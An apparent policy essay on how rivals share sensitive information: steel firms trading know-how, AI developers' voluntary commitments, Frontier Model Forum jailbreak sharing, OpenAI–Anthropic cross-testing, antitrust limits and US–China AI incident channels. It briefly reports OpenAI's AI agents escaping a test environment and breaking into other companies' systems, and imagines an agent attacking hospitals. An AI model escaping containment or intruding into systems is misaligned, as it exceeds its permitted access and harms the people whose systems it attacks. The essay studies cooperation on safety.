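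Six cases are too few to prove any of this, and they differ in too many other ways. For example, Argentina and Brazil were not fighting over territory, while India and Pakistan have fought repeatedly over Kashmir. That alone might explain the contrast between the two pairs.

Where exchanges grew, political relations had generally begun to improve before the important disclosures. India and Pakistan have disclosed information on time for 35 years, but this has not improved their relationship. It would therefore be unwise to expect exchanging information to make two governments want to cooperate.

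But wanting to cooperate was not enough either. Washington and Moscow could not agree how to measure an explosion until they had measured two together, and a friendly agreement did not stop Brazil's overflights. Disclosure seems to matter most when each rival wants a deal but cannot yet tell whether the other would keep it. Such periods can be short. The United States and the Soviet Union went from the Washington summit to the second joint test in only nine months, partly because they already had instruments to try and an unratified treaty to use them for. AI rivals that are not ready for a serious exchange could still prepare the tests and equipment now.

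## What AI developers have shared with each other

Engineers at competing companies sometimes exchange trade secrets over the telephone, without the formal agreements that governments usually use to exchange military information. Eric von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, studied this practice at American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. About 40 companies ran such mills, and many competed directly.

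Von Hippel interviewed managers at the four largest companies and at six others picked at random. All ten companies routinely traded know-how that they regarded as their own, sometimes with direct rivals. Some trained a competitor's workers for free, or sent staff to help it set up unfamiliar equipment. He also interviewed an eleventh company, Quanex, because others had named it as an exception, and it did not trade. Quanex thought it had nothing to learn from the minimills and saw makers of specialty steel as its real competitors. It said secrecy was normal among those makers. Von Hippel could not check these accounts, but the ten companies independently described very similar behaviour.

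Typically, an engineer with a problem called someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer refused if the information was vital to his own company. Otherwise he helped, as long as the caller seemed likely to know something useful in the future. Nobody kept a tally, but people who received help felt strongly obliged to return it. They could also easily check the advice by trying it straight away. Chaparral, one of the largest companies, used something very close to tit-for-tat for plant visits, admitting only competitors that admitted its own people.

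### When engineers stopped sharing

Von Hippel uses a prisoner's dilemma to explain the trading and its limits. Suppose two companies each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. Each piece is worth *v* to a company even if its rival has it too, and an extra *x* if the rival does not. A company loses *x* by sharing its own piece and gains *v* by receiving the other's. Both companies do better by trading than by keeping their know-how secret if *v* is greater than *x*.

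With these payoffs, tit-for-tat holds if the continuation probability is at least *x*/*v*. If *v* is 10 and *x* is 4, the two companies need at least a 40 percent chance of another trade. If *x* rises to 12, no continuation probability is high enough, because each company loses more by giving up its secret than it gains from the other's.

Aerospace engineers said they normally shared most know-how freely, but stopped when a competition for an important government contract was approaching and started again once someone had won it. A rival could usually work out the same solution for itself, but not in time for the bid, so exclusive knowledge was briefly worth much more. AI developers may have a similar reason to stop sharing before a major release. If they agreed on these pauses in advance, they wouldn't mistake a pause for a refusal to cooperate.

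*Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (1990) tested the idea on a larger scale. In 1987, Stephan Schrader sent a questionnaire to 477 technical managers at specialty steel and minimill companies and got 294 usable replies. Of the managers who replied, 83 percent had given technical information to someone at another steel company in the previous year. Schrader asked half of those he surveyed about the last request they had granted and the other half about the last one they had refused, which gave him 119 cases of sharing and 85 refusals to compare.

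Managers were more likely to refuse if the caller worked for a direct competitor, if the information was important to their own company, or if the caller could not easily get it elsewhere. They were more likely to help a caller with a lot of technical knowledge. The factor that best distinguished helping from refusing was whether the manager expected helping to improve the chance of getting information back. Friendship made no significant difference to the decision, though it may have influenced whom people called. Managers still shared with direct competitors, who probably received about 29 percent of the shared information.

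A manager who refused to reciprocate also risked losing more than one source, because news of uncooperative behaviour spread quickly in the industry. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a bad reputation could spread at least as quickly among them, provided that the others can tell who is withholding information.

Managers whose companies traded rated their company's success at 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.7 among those whose companies did not. This is weak evidence that trading helps companies succeed, since successful companies also have more to offer. The steel industry was improving through many small refinements, most of which a competent rival could have found for itself, whereas a new way to train AI models may be worth far more to the company that keeps it secret. The steel evidence therefore supports trading fixes for common faults much better than it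 supports trading algorithmic secrets. Von Hippel's example of chemical companies sharing what they know about the hazards of dioxin is close to what AI developers have tried to do.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to share information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

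Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that the companies had done what they promised. They divided the commitment on information into four parts:

| What Wang and colleagues looked for | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Joining a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
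| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| Belonging to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 |

All 16 companies met the first requirement by joining a consortium set up by the US government, but membership does not show that any of them shared anything there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared information with government. Both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

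The scores may be too low, because the companies had not promised to publish what they shared and may have shared more in private. For the same reason, a company that kept the promise could not tell from the public record whether its rivals had kept it too. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments, so no company could safely make its own sharing depend on what the others did. As Wang and colleagues recommend, future commitments should specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

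### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The companies went further through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the dangers of frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

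- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human control.

Experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what the members could share. The steel engineers needed no such process, but each was deciding about one small piece of know-how. The agreement also limits how members may use the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, safety tests and plans for dealing with incidents. A member may therefore use a jailbreak shared by a rival to repair its own model, but not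 to improve a product in some unrelated way. The other members would find it hard to check compliance, because they cannot see how a company's engineers use the information.

Frontier Model Forum members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures by February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. In May the Forum said the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. Both accounts come from the Forum itself and contain no figures. The Forum also did not specify whether any member disclosed a dangerous capability before releasing the model that had it, which would have been a much bigger step than sharing a jailbreak.

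Jailbreaks are suitable to exchange early for the same reasons that faults in a shared safety test are. But the Forum's published accounts don't describe any rule linking what a member receives to what it contributes. In a group of six, one company could take the others' findings and send only minor ones of its own. The others could punish it by withholding their findings, but if everything goes to the whole group, this would also deprive members that had done nothing wrong.

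An outside threat may have brought the members closer together. The online article *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models through distillation. Several of Schrader's interviewees had similarly seen steel companies become more willing to trade information once foreign competitors arrived. Such cooperation helps the members against a common rival, so it is weak evidence that they would share as readily with a Chinese developer.

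The Forum describes the exchange among its six members as a first step. It plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards surrounding its models so that they would not interfere with the tests. OpenAI used the Claude models through a public API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model, so it needed no access to their weights or training methods.

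The results did not clearly favour either company. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions, which avoided some errors but made them less useful. An online summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes o3 as better aligned than Claude Opus 4 in most respects, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as more willing than comparable Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests. Anthropic found no extreme misalignment in any of the models.

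OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models better and because one set of tests used attacks originally designed to defeat OpenAI's models. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. This is a small example of noise, since without that correction OpenAI would have reported a weakness in the Claude models that was largely due to its own grader's errors.

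The exercise was well designed as a first step between rivals. Both companies exposed their models to similar scrutiny and published their findings in late August, and each could repeat the other's tests if it doubted the results. The stakes were low, because anyone with an API account could already have run many of the same tests, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out. But because each company published its findings about the other's models, each could see whether its rival would treat it fairly.

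In August 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude because, in Anthropic's view, OpenAI had broken its terms of service. The dispute could easily have ended the exercise, but the two companies still published their results later that month, as SQ Magazine noted at the time. They evidently kept a commercial quarrel separate from their safety work, at least once the testing was done. This is encouraging, but the withdrawal also shows how easily one company can cut off the access that such tests need. A future agreement could guarantee a separate account for safety testing that stays open during other disputes.

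It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated the exercise or extended it to unreleased models. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (March 2026), the lawyer Nicholas Felstead still used the 2025 tests as his example of what developers could do together, and treated tests of unreleased models as something for the future. Testing before release would be more useful because the developer could still fix a fault or delay the model, but it would also show a rival how far ahead the developer was.

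### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for help with a problem that none of these exchanges addresses. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI may soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ..."

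Employees of frontier AI labs have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would need. They do not ask for a slowdown now. The blogger thezvi reproduces the letter with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Almost half of the early signatures came from Anthropic. Employees of Google and Meta also signed, but xAI staff were conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording.

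Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, which may be too pessimistic. If the signatories mean that their companies would slow down once they were sure the others would too, they are describing a trust dilemma, which better verification might be enough to solve. But we cannot tell from a signature which game a company is playing, because a company that planned to exploit the others' restraint could endorse the letter just as easily.

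The claim about competitive pressure is probably right about a long slowdown, but short pauses seem possible. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies. Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI apparently didn't wait for its rivals to pause too.

That disclosure, and Anthropic's announcement in June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code, gave other developers useful information. But both were public statements, and neither depended on a response from rivals. They also combined a warning with evidence of progress, and such evidence can make rivals speed up. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the letter, wanted American companies to start by being more open about their training, their internal use of models and the pace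 of their progress. Such disclosures would be much better evidence of a company's intentions than its endorsement.

It is unclear whether developers have started any new exchanges with each other since the letter. The letter does not commit them to any, because it addresses its request to the government. One reason for involving the government is that companies might break the law by agreeing among themselves to slow down.

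### What US competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, works through how this might apply to AI developers. His analysis, together with his later article, suggests roughly the following:

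| What the companies do | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| One company publishes a warning or pauses by its own decision | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Companies exchange information on cyber threats to defend against them | Exempt under a 2015 law on cybersecurity |
| Companies share safety methods or incident reports, or test each other's public models | Rule of reason, and probably lawful |
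| Companies give each other access to unreleased models and private research | Probably rule of reason, with a less certain result |
| Companies all pause when a shared auditor finds a danger in any one model | Risky, but they could argue for the rule of reason |
| Companies agree directly to pause development | Considerable risk of automatic illegality |
| Companies agree on a minimum price for their safest models | Almost certainly illegal |
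| Companies pause because a law requires it | No violation |

A direct agreement to pause is legally risky because the companies would be limiting what they produce, which is one of the main things the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. Their good intentions would do little to reduce that risk. OpenAI's charter could raise the same problem. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but helping would presumably require an agreement with the competitor.

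The early steps of a staged exchange are therefore the safest legally, and mutual restraint is the riskiest. Legal uncertainty can still discourage companies from taking the early steps. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. In June 2026 the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that the industry still needed clear guidance on what security information it could share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

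It is hard to tell how much the law has held the companies back. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models, but both also had commercial reasons to keep their unreleased models private. The Forum's members found a legal way to share narrower information. Clearer rules would help most where companies want to cooperate and only their lawyers object.

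Felstead proposes several changes:

- **Joint research.** Congress could expand a law that already gives joint research projects the benefit of the rule of reason and limits the damages they may have to pay. The law does not cover agreements to restrict output, so he would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and a review.
- **Information about AI risks.** Congress could add an explicit exemption for this, modelled on the one for cyber threats.
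- **Guidance.** The two agencies could issue new guidelines that protect honest safety research. Companies could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before they carry it out.

New guidelines would be the quickest of these options, but they would give less protection than a law. A federal agency's promise not to prosecute would not stop state attorneys general or private companies from bringing antitrust cases.

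### Whether safety cooperation could hide a cartel

There are good reasons for legal suspicion of such exchanges. Suppose company A tells company B that its next model has failed a safety test and will be three months late. Even if the warning is honest, B now knows that it has three months without a new competitor, so it can delay its own release or keep its prices high. If both companies come to expect such messages, they can compete less without discussing prices. Felstead gives another example: developers could agree on high prices for safe models and defend them as a way to pay for safety research.

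A club of the largest companies could harm smaller developers too. If only its members receive warnings about new jailbreaks, their models will be safer than those of outsiders, who may lose customers as a result. The largest companies might also welcome a slowdown that made it harder for newcomers to catch up.

Felstead replies that Congress can protect safety work without exempting AI developers from antitrust law altogether. An exemption would cover only specific kinds of cooperation, and the agencies could still prosecute companies that used it as a cover for something else. The argument is convincing for faults in safety tests and for jailbreaks, which reveal almost nothing about prices or release dates. It is less convincing for pauses, because the companies that would benefit from weaker competition would also judge whether the danger was serious enough to justify one.

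An independent auditor with fixed tests would reduce that conflict of interest. A pause required by law would reduce it further and remove the antitrust problem, which is a good argument for the kind of government involvement that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want. For ordinary exchanges, the companies could keep release dates and prices out of their messages and give a regulator copies of them all. The Forum could also pass urgent warnings to developers outside it, even those with nothing to offer in return.

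### One standing channel and several single acts

None of this clearly amounts to a staged exchange. The steel engineers came closest, since they helped people they thought would help them in return. But neither von Hippel nor Schrader tracked whether pairs of companies went on to share more valuable secrets.

The 2025 joint tests between AI developers were a complete and fairly equal first step, but no second step is known. The Forum's agreement is more promising because it created a channel that its members can use repeatedly. However, its three categories were the same in May 2026 as in March 2025, and the members' announced plans mostly concern sharing with more parties rather than sharing more sensitive information with each other. The members may be doing more in private, but outsiders, including other rivals, could not learn from it or copy it.

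The Forum could change this without publishing anything dangerous. Each year it could report how many findings each member had contributed, how many of them the receivers had reproduced, and how many had led to a repair. A simple count would encourage companies to send lots of trivial findings, so the receivers would need to rate how useful each one was. The Forum could then begin a staged exchange by giving members whose contributions scored well earlier access to the others' most sensitive findings, while still sending urgent warnings to everyone.

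## What the United States and China have agreed to share

The American and Chinese governments are at an earlier stage than the AI developers. They have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of incidents, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign that either had disclosed anything under those agreements.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Date | Official step |
|---|---|
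| 14 May 2024 | The two governments hold their first talks devoted to AI, in Geneva |
| 16 November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to resume AI talks |
| 19–20 September 2026 | Trade negotiators discuss AI in New York, and the Americans propose a system of incident notices |
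| 23–25 September | Xi visits Washington, and the two sides agree on a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| 10 November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes what he expects the dialogue to cover |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| Mid-December | The two leaders are due to meet again, at the G20 summit in Miami |

The Geneva talks don't seem to have led to any exchange of information. Technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two governments issued separate accounts of the talks and announced no second round before Biden left office.

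The nuclear statement six months later was more substantial, but it was a promise about conduct and disclosed no information. Neither country can check that the other is keeping the promise without seeing how the other's nuclear command system works, which is among the last things either would reveal.

Bessent has led the American side of the new talks. In September he and other American officials proposed incident notices to Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the AI discussions as part of that weekend's trade consultations. Combining AI and trade talks gives AI safety the attention of very senior people, but a quarrel over tariffs could easily stop the AI talks.

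### Two accounts of the September agreement

The two governments published their accounts of the Washington summit within about a day of each other. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese account is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes their passages on AI side by side.

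| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, however, uses only "AI". The difference matters because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, which nobody says exist yet. If an ordinary model was involved in a cyberattack, an official who wanted to avoid sending a notice could argue that the attack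 was not an SI incident.

The difference between "by" and "in" is smaller. A meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording. Neither text defines an exchange, so a working session between engineers and a brief conversation between ministers might both qualify.

Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. She reports that some experts still considered the summit's steps important because working groups can stop problems from escalating. That seems a fair judgement, since the agreement sets up a channel for exchanging information but doesn't specify what information will be exchanged.

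### Whether the November exchange took place

In the weeks after the summit, China disclosed little about its plans. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

Bessent was more specific in a speech on 10 November, saying that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. He described the channel as agreed but not yet working.

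Trump and Xi met nine days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention a round of the dialogue, the incident channel or military AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hold back innovation.

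It is unconfirmed whether the exchange due in November took place. Officials may have held it privately in Shenzhen, or the two governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Neither government appears to have published a list of topics, a set of testing practices or a date for opening the channel.

The only new result Washington announced concerned military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the rule both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only major operations. Most uses of AI in war, such as a drone choosing between two small targets, would be covered by the first version but not the second. Neither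 side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The public descriptions of the channel leave out four things it would need to support a staged exchange. Officials may have settled some of them privately, but outsiders cannot tell.

The first is a definition of a reportable incident. Berkowitz writes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what kind of notice each side would give. Without a definition, each side learns almost nothing from the other's silence. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China would report honestly, and a 60 percent chance that China will have an incident within six months that clearly meets an agreed definition. If six months pass without a notice, the chance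 that China is honest falls to 48 percent. If the definition is so vague that an honest government would have only a 10 percent chance of sending a notice in that time, the figure falls only to 68 percent, so China could hide a serious incident and lose very little trust.

A clear definition creates a different problem, because an honest government that had no incidents also loses trust by staying silent. The two sides could reduce this problem by exchanging a short statement every three months, even when they have nothing to report. A government that hid an incident would then have to make a false statement in writing, which a leak or a whistleblower could later expose.

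EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* also points out that the public statements don't identify who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert. If a notice goes to the wrong ministry and sits there for two days, the sender can't tell the delay from a refusal. Naming officers on both sides would rule out this innocent explanation for silence and make the others easier to judge.

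Lonergan also points out that the arrangement has no verification. This matters even for a simple warning, because a government could pass off a deliberate cyberattack as an accident. Suppose Beijing reports that a Chinese company's AI agent has escaped and is breaking into American hospitals. Washington would need information it can check. If the notice includes the addresses the agent is using and a copy of its code, American defenders can look for both in their own records within hours. They can also see whether the attacks stop when Beijing says it has shut the agent down.

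Finally, a sender does not know how the receiver will respond. If the first government to report an accident sees its notice published in the newspapers or used to argue for new sanctions, it will probably not send another. The receiver should at least promise to acknowledge the notice, keep it confidential for an agreed period and report whether it has seen any related damage. That report would give the sender a small disclosure in return.

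These gaps could affect the two sides unequally. American companies have already published accounts of serious incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, so Beijing might learn nothing new from a later notice from Washington. If Chinese companies publish less, Beijing would reveal more with each notice it sent. Washington could compensate by adding technical details the companies had left out.

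### Earlier hotlines that went unanswered

The two countries have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. These lines have often failed in crises. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan, and senior Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls for hours. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained that when Americans used the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

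Other calls have got through, including two in October 2020 and January 2021 in which General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not about to attack. China was worried both times and had something to gain from talking. In 2001 and 2023 it was angry, and answering quickly might have looked like a concession.

There are at least two other explanations. Chinese officers often can't discuss a crisis until the political leadership has decided on a position, so the officers who could answer a call may not be free to speak. Chinese officials have also compared crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage people to drive too fast. In their view, the United States would take more risks with its ships and planes near China if a phone call could always limit the consequences.

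The second objection is weaker for AI, since having a way to apologise would hardly make Washington more willing to release a dangerous model. But the first applies fully, because an AI incident could spread in minutes and a duty officer who needs approval from the top would respond too slowly. The channel should therefore carry written notices that a junior officer can acknowledge without taking a position on them. The line between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, carried text instead of speech, and operators tested it every hour. Frequent tests would also give both sides a record of normal response times, so an unusual delay would stand out.

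The two militaries have agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's list from September. If they do, how reliably each side responds under it will be useful evidence of how the AI channel might perform, because both would involve some of the same political habits.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Unofficial talks have already dealt with part of the problem of definitions. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and Tsinghua University's CISS have held a dialogue on AI and national security. The participants, who include researchers, former officials and retired officers, have worked on joint definitions of AI terms that people in the two countries had understood differently.

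Exchanging definitions is a good example of an early and less sensitive step. A definition doesn't disclose any model, method or location, but it can reveal how the other side thinks. If American experts take "human control" to mean that a person approves each strike, and Chinese experts take it to mean that a person can switch the system off, a promise to keep humans in control would mean different things to each side. The understanding that Bessent described in November has this weakness.

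The experts in the dialogue can't commit their governments, and a defence ministry may later reject a definition they agreed to. It is also hard to tell how much the dialogue shaped the official agreements, since both governments had heard the same concerns from other sources. Still, officials who need a definition of an AI incident could start from the experts' work. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on a discussion at Brookings in October about how the two countries could conduct their talks.

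### Arguments over whether to talk at all

Supporters of limited technical exchanges, including those at Brookings and CISS, argue that the two governments can start them before they trust each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before they need one. The two countries also share some worries. Lonergan quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper on military AI that warned of strategic miscalculation and escalating conflict. She adds that China sees AI as a threat to Communist Party rule as well as to international security, so Beijing may want to discuss some dangers that Washington does not recognise as safety problems.

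Bessent also favours talks, but for a different reason. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said he did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead. He wanted the United States to set best practices based on its own values and then spread them to the world. In November he added that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

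He may be right that the American lead makes China more willing to talk, but in Stafford and Trager's model a growing lead also makes the leader less willing to share. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An exchange is also not reciprocal if one side sets all the practices. China would have little reason to reveal its own testing methods if Washington had already decided whose methods would become the standard.

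American sceptics fear that China would use the talks to learn how American developers test and improve their models, or to gain time while it catches up. The first fear is reasonable if the two sides discuss how to get the best performance out of a model, but much less so if they discuss incident notices. The September agreement does not limit what either country builds, so China could gain time only if Washington held back policies such as new chip controls to protect the dialogue, and it has not done so. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

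Those restrictions are central to Beijing's complaint. On the same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. Mao replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups around it, as Zeng (2026) reported for China News Service. In September another spokesman had said China was ready to continue the AI dialogue but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Xinhua's Japanese service (2026) quotes him linking the dialogue to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

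Both governments use the word "reciprocity", but they seem to apply it to different things. Washington treats chip controls as a national security matter, separate from any exchange about safety. Beijing can argue that a country which denies it chips is not treating it as an equal, even if that country sends it incident notices. Critics may reply that China uses talk of equality to seek chips that would help it win the race. Both arguments could be right. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize "the commanding heights" of science and technology.

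Trying to settle this argument before exchanging anything would be a mistake. An incident notice benefits both countries regardless of which chips China can buy, so neither needs to trade it for something else. More valuable disclosures may be harder to keep separate from the dispute over chips.

### An illustration of the next year

The following sequence is invented, and neither government has proposed it. It assumes that the leaders approve a trial when they meet in Miami. In each step, both sides send their items on the same day.

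| Time in 2027 | What each side sends | An adequate answer | If the answer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Names of duty officers, and a proposed definition of a serious incident with examples | They agree on a definition within a month, and officers acknowledge unannounced test messages within two hours, day or night | Fix the cause and repeat the tests before going further |
| April | A confidential account of one past incident that was not already public | The incident is of similar seriousness, and the receiver can confirm at least one important detail for itself | Ask for the missing detail, then exchange another item of the same size |
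| July | A fault in a safety test that both countries use, with the inputs that expose it | The receiver reproduces the fault and reports the result, and the two faults are about equally useful | Stay with faults in tests until both sides have received something they can use |
| October | A list of civilian data centres with computing power equal to 10,000 or more H100 chips | The list includes the large sites that the receiver has already found, and chip counts fit the power supplies | Ask privately about any missing site before treating it as a lie |

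The February step tests whether each government can answer at all. A country that planned to exploit the exchange would also pass, so a good result is evidence of competence but not of good intentions. Given the hotline record, evidence of competence is still useful.

By April each government has to reveal something that may embarrass it. Repeating a company's press release would not be adequate, nor would describing a customer-service chatbot that gave out wrong prices. The receiving government could confirm an important detail by finding traces of an attack in its own networks or reproducing the fault on one of its own models. Both governments would first need their developers to report incidents to them, as Barnett recommends.

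The July step would make the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects somewhat more concrete. It leaves out methods for getting the best performance from a model, which are too sensitive for an early step. A document of general principles, however long, would not be an adequate answer, because the receiver could not test anything in it.

The October list is the most reassuring of the four steps, though a government that meant to cheat later might still send an honest list. If all four steps went well, the United States and China would each know that the other could give accurate answers on time, and they could next try giving each other advance notice of large training runs. They would still have little evidence that either would respect a limit on those runs.

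Even this modest programme could easily fail. If each step had an 80 percent chance of getting adequate answers from both sides, the chance of all four succeeding would be only 41 percent. New chip controls or a crisis over Taiwan could also interrupt the sequence. The two governments should therefore agree in February that the duty officers will keep answering even if the later steps stop, and they should keep sending the test messages during any dispute.
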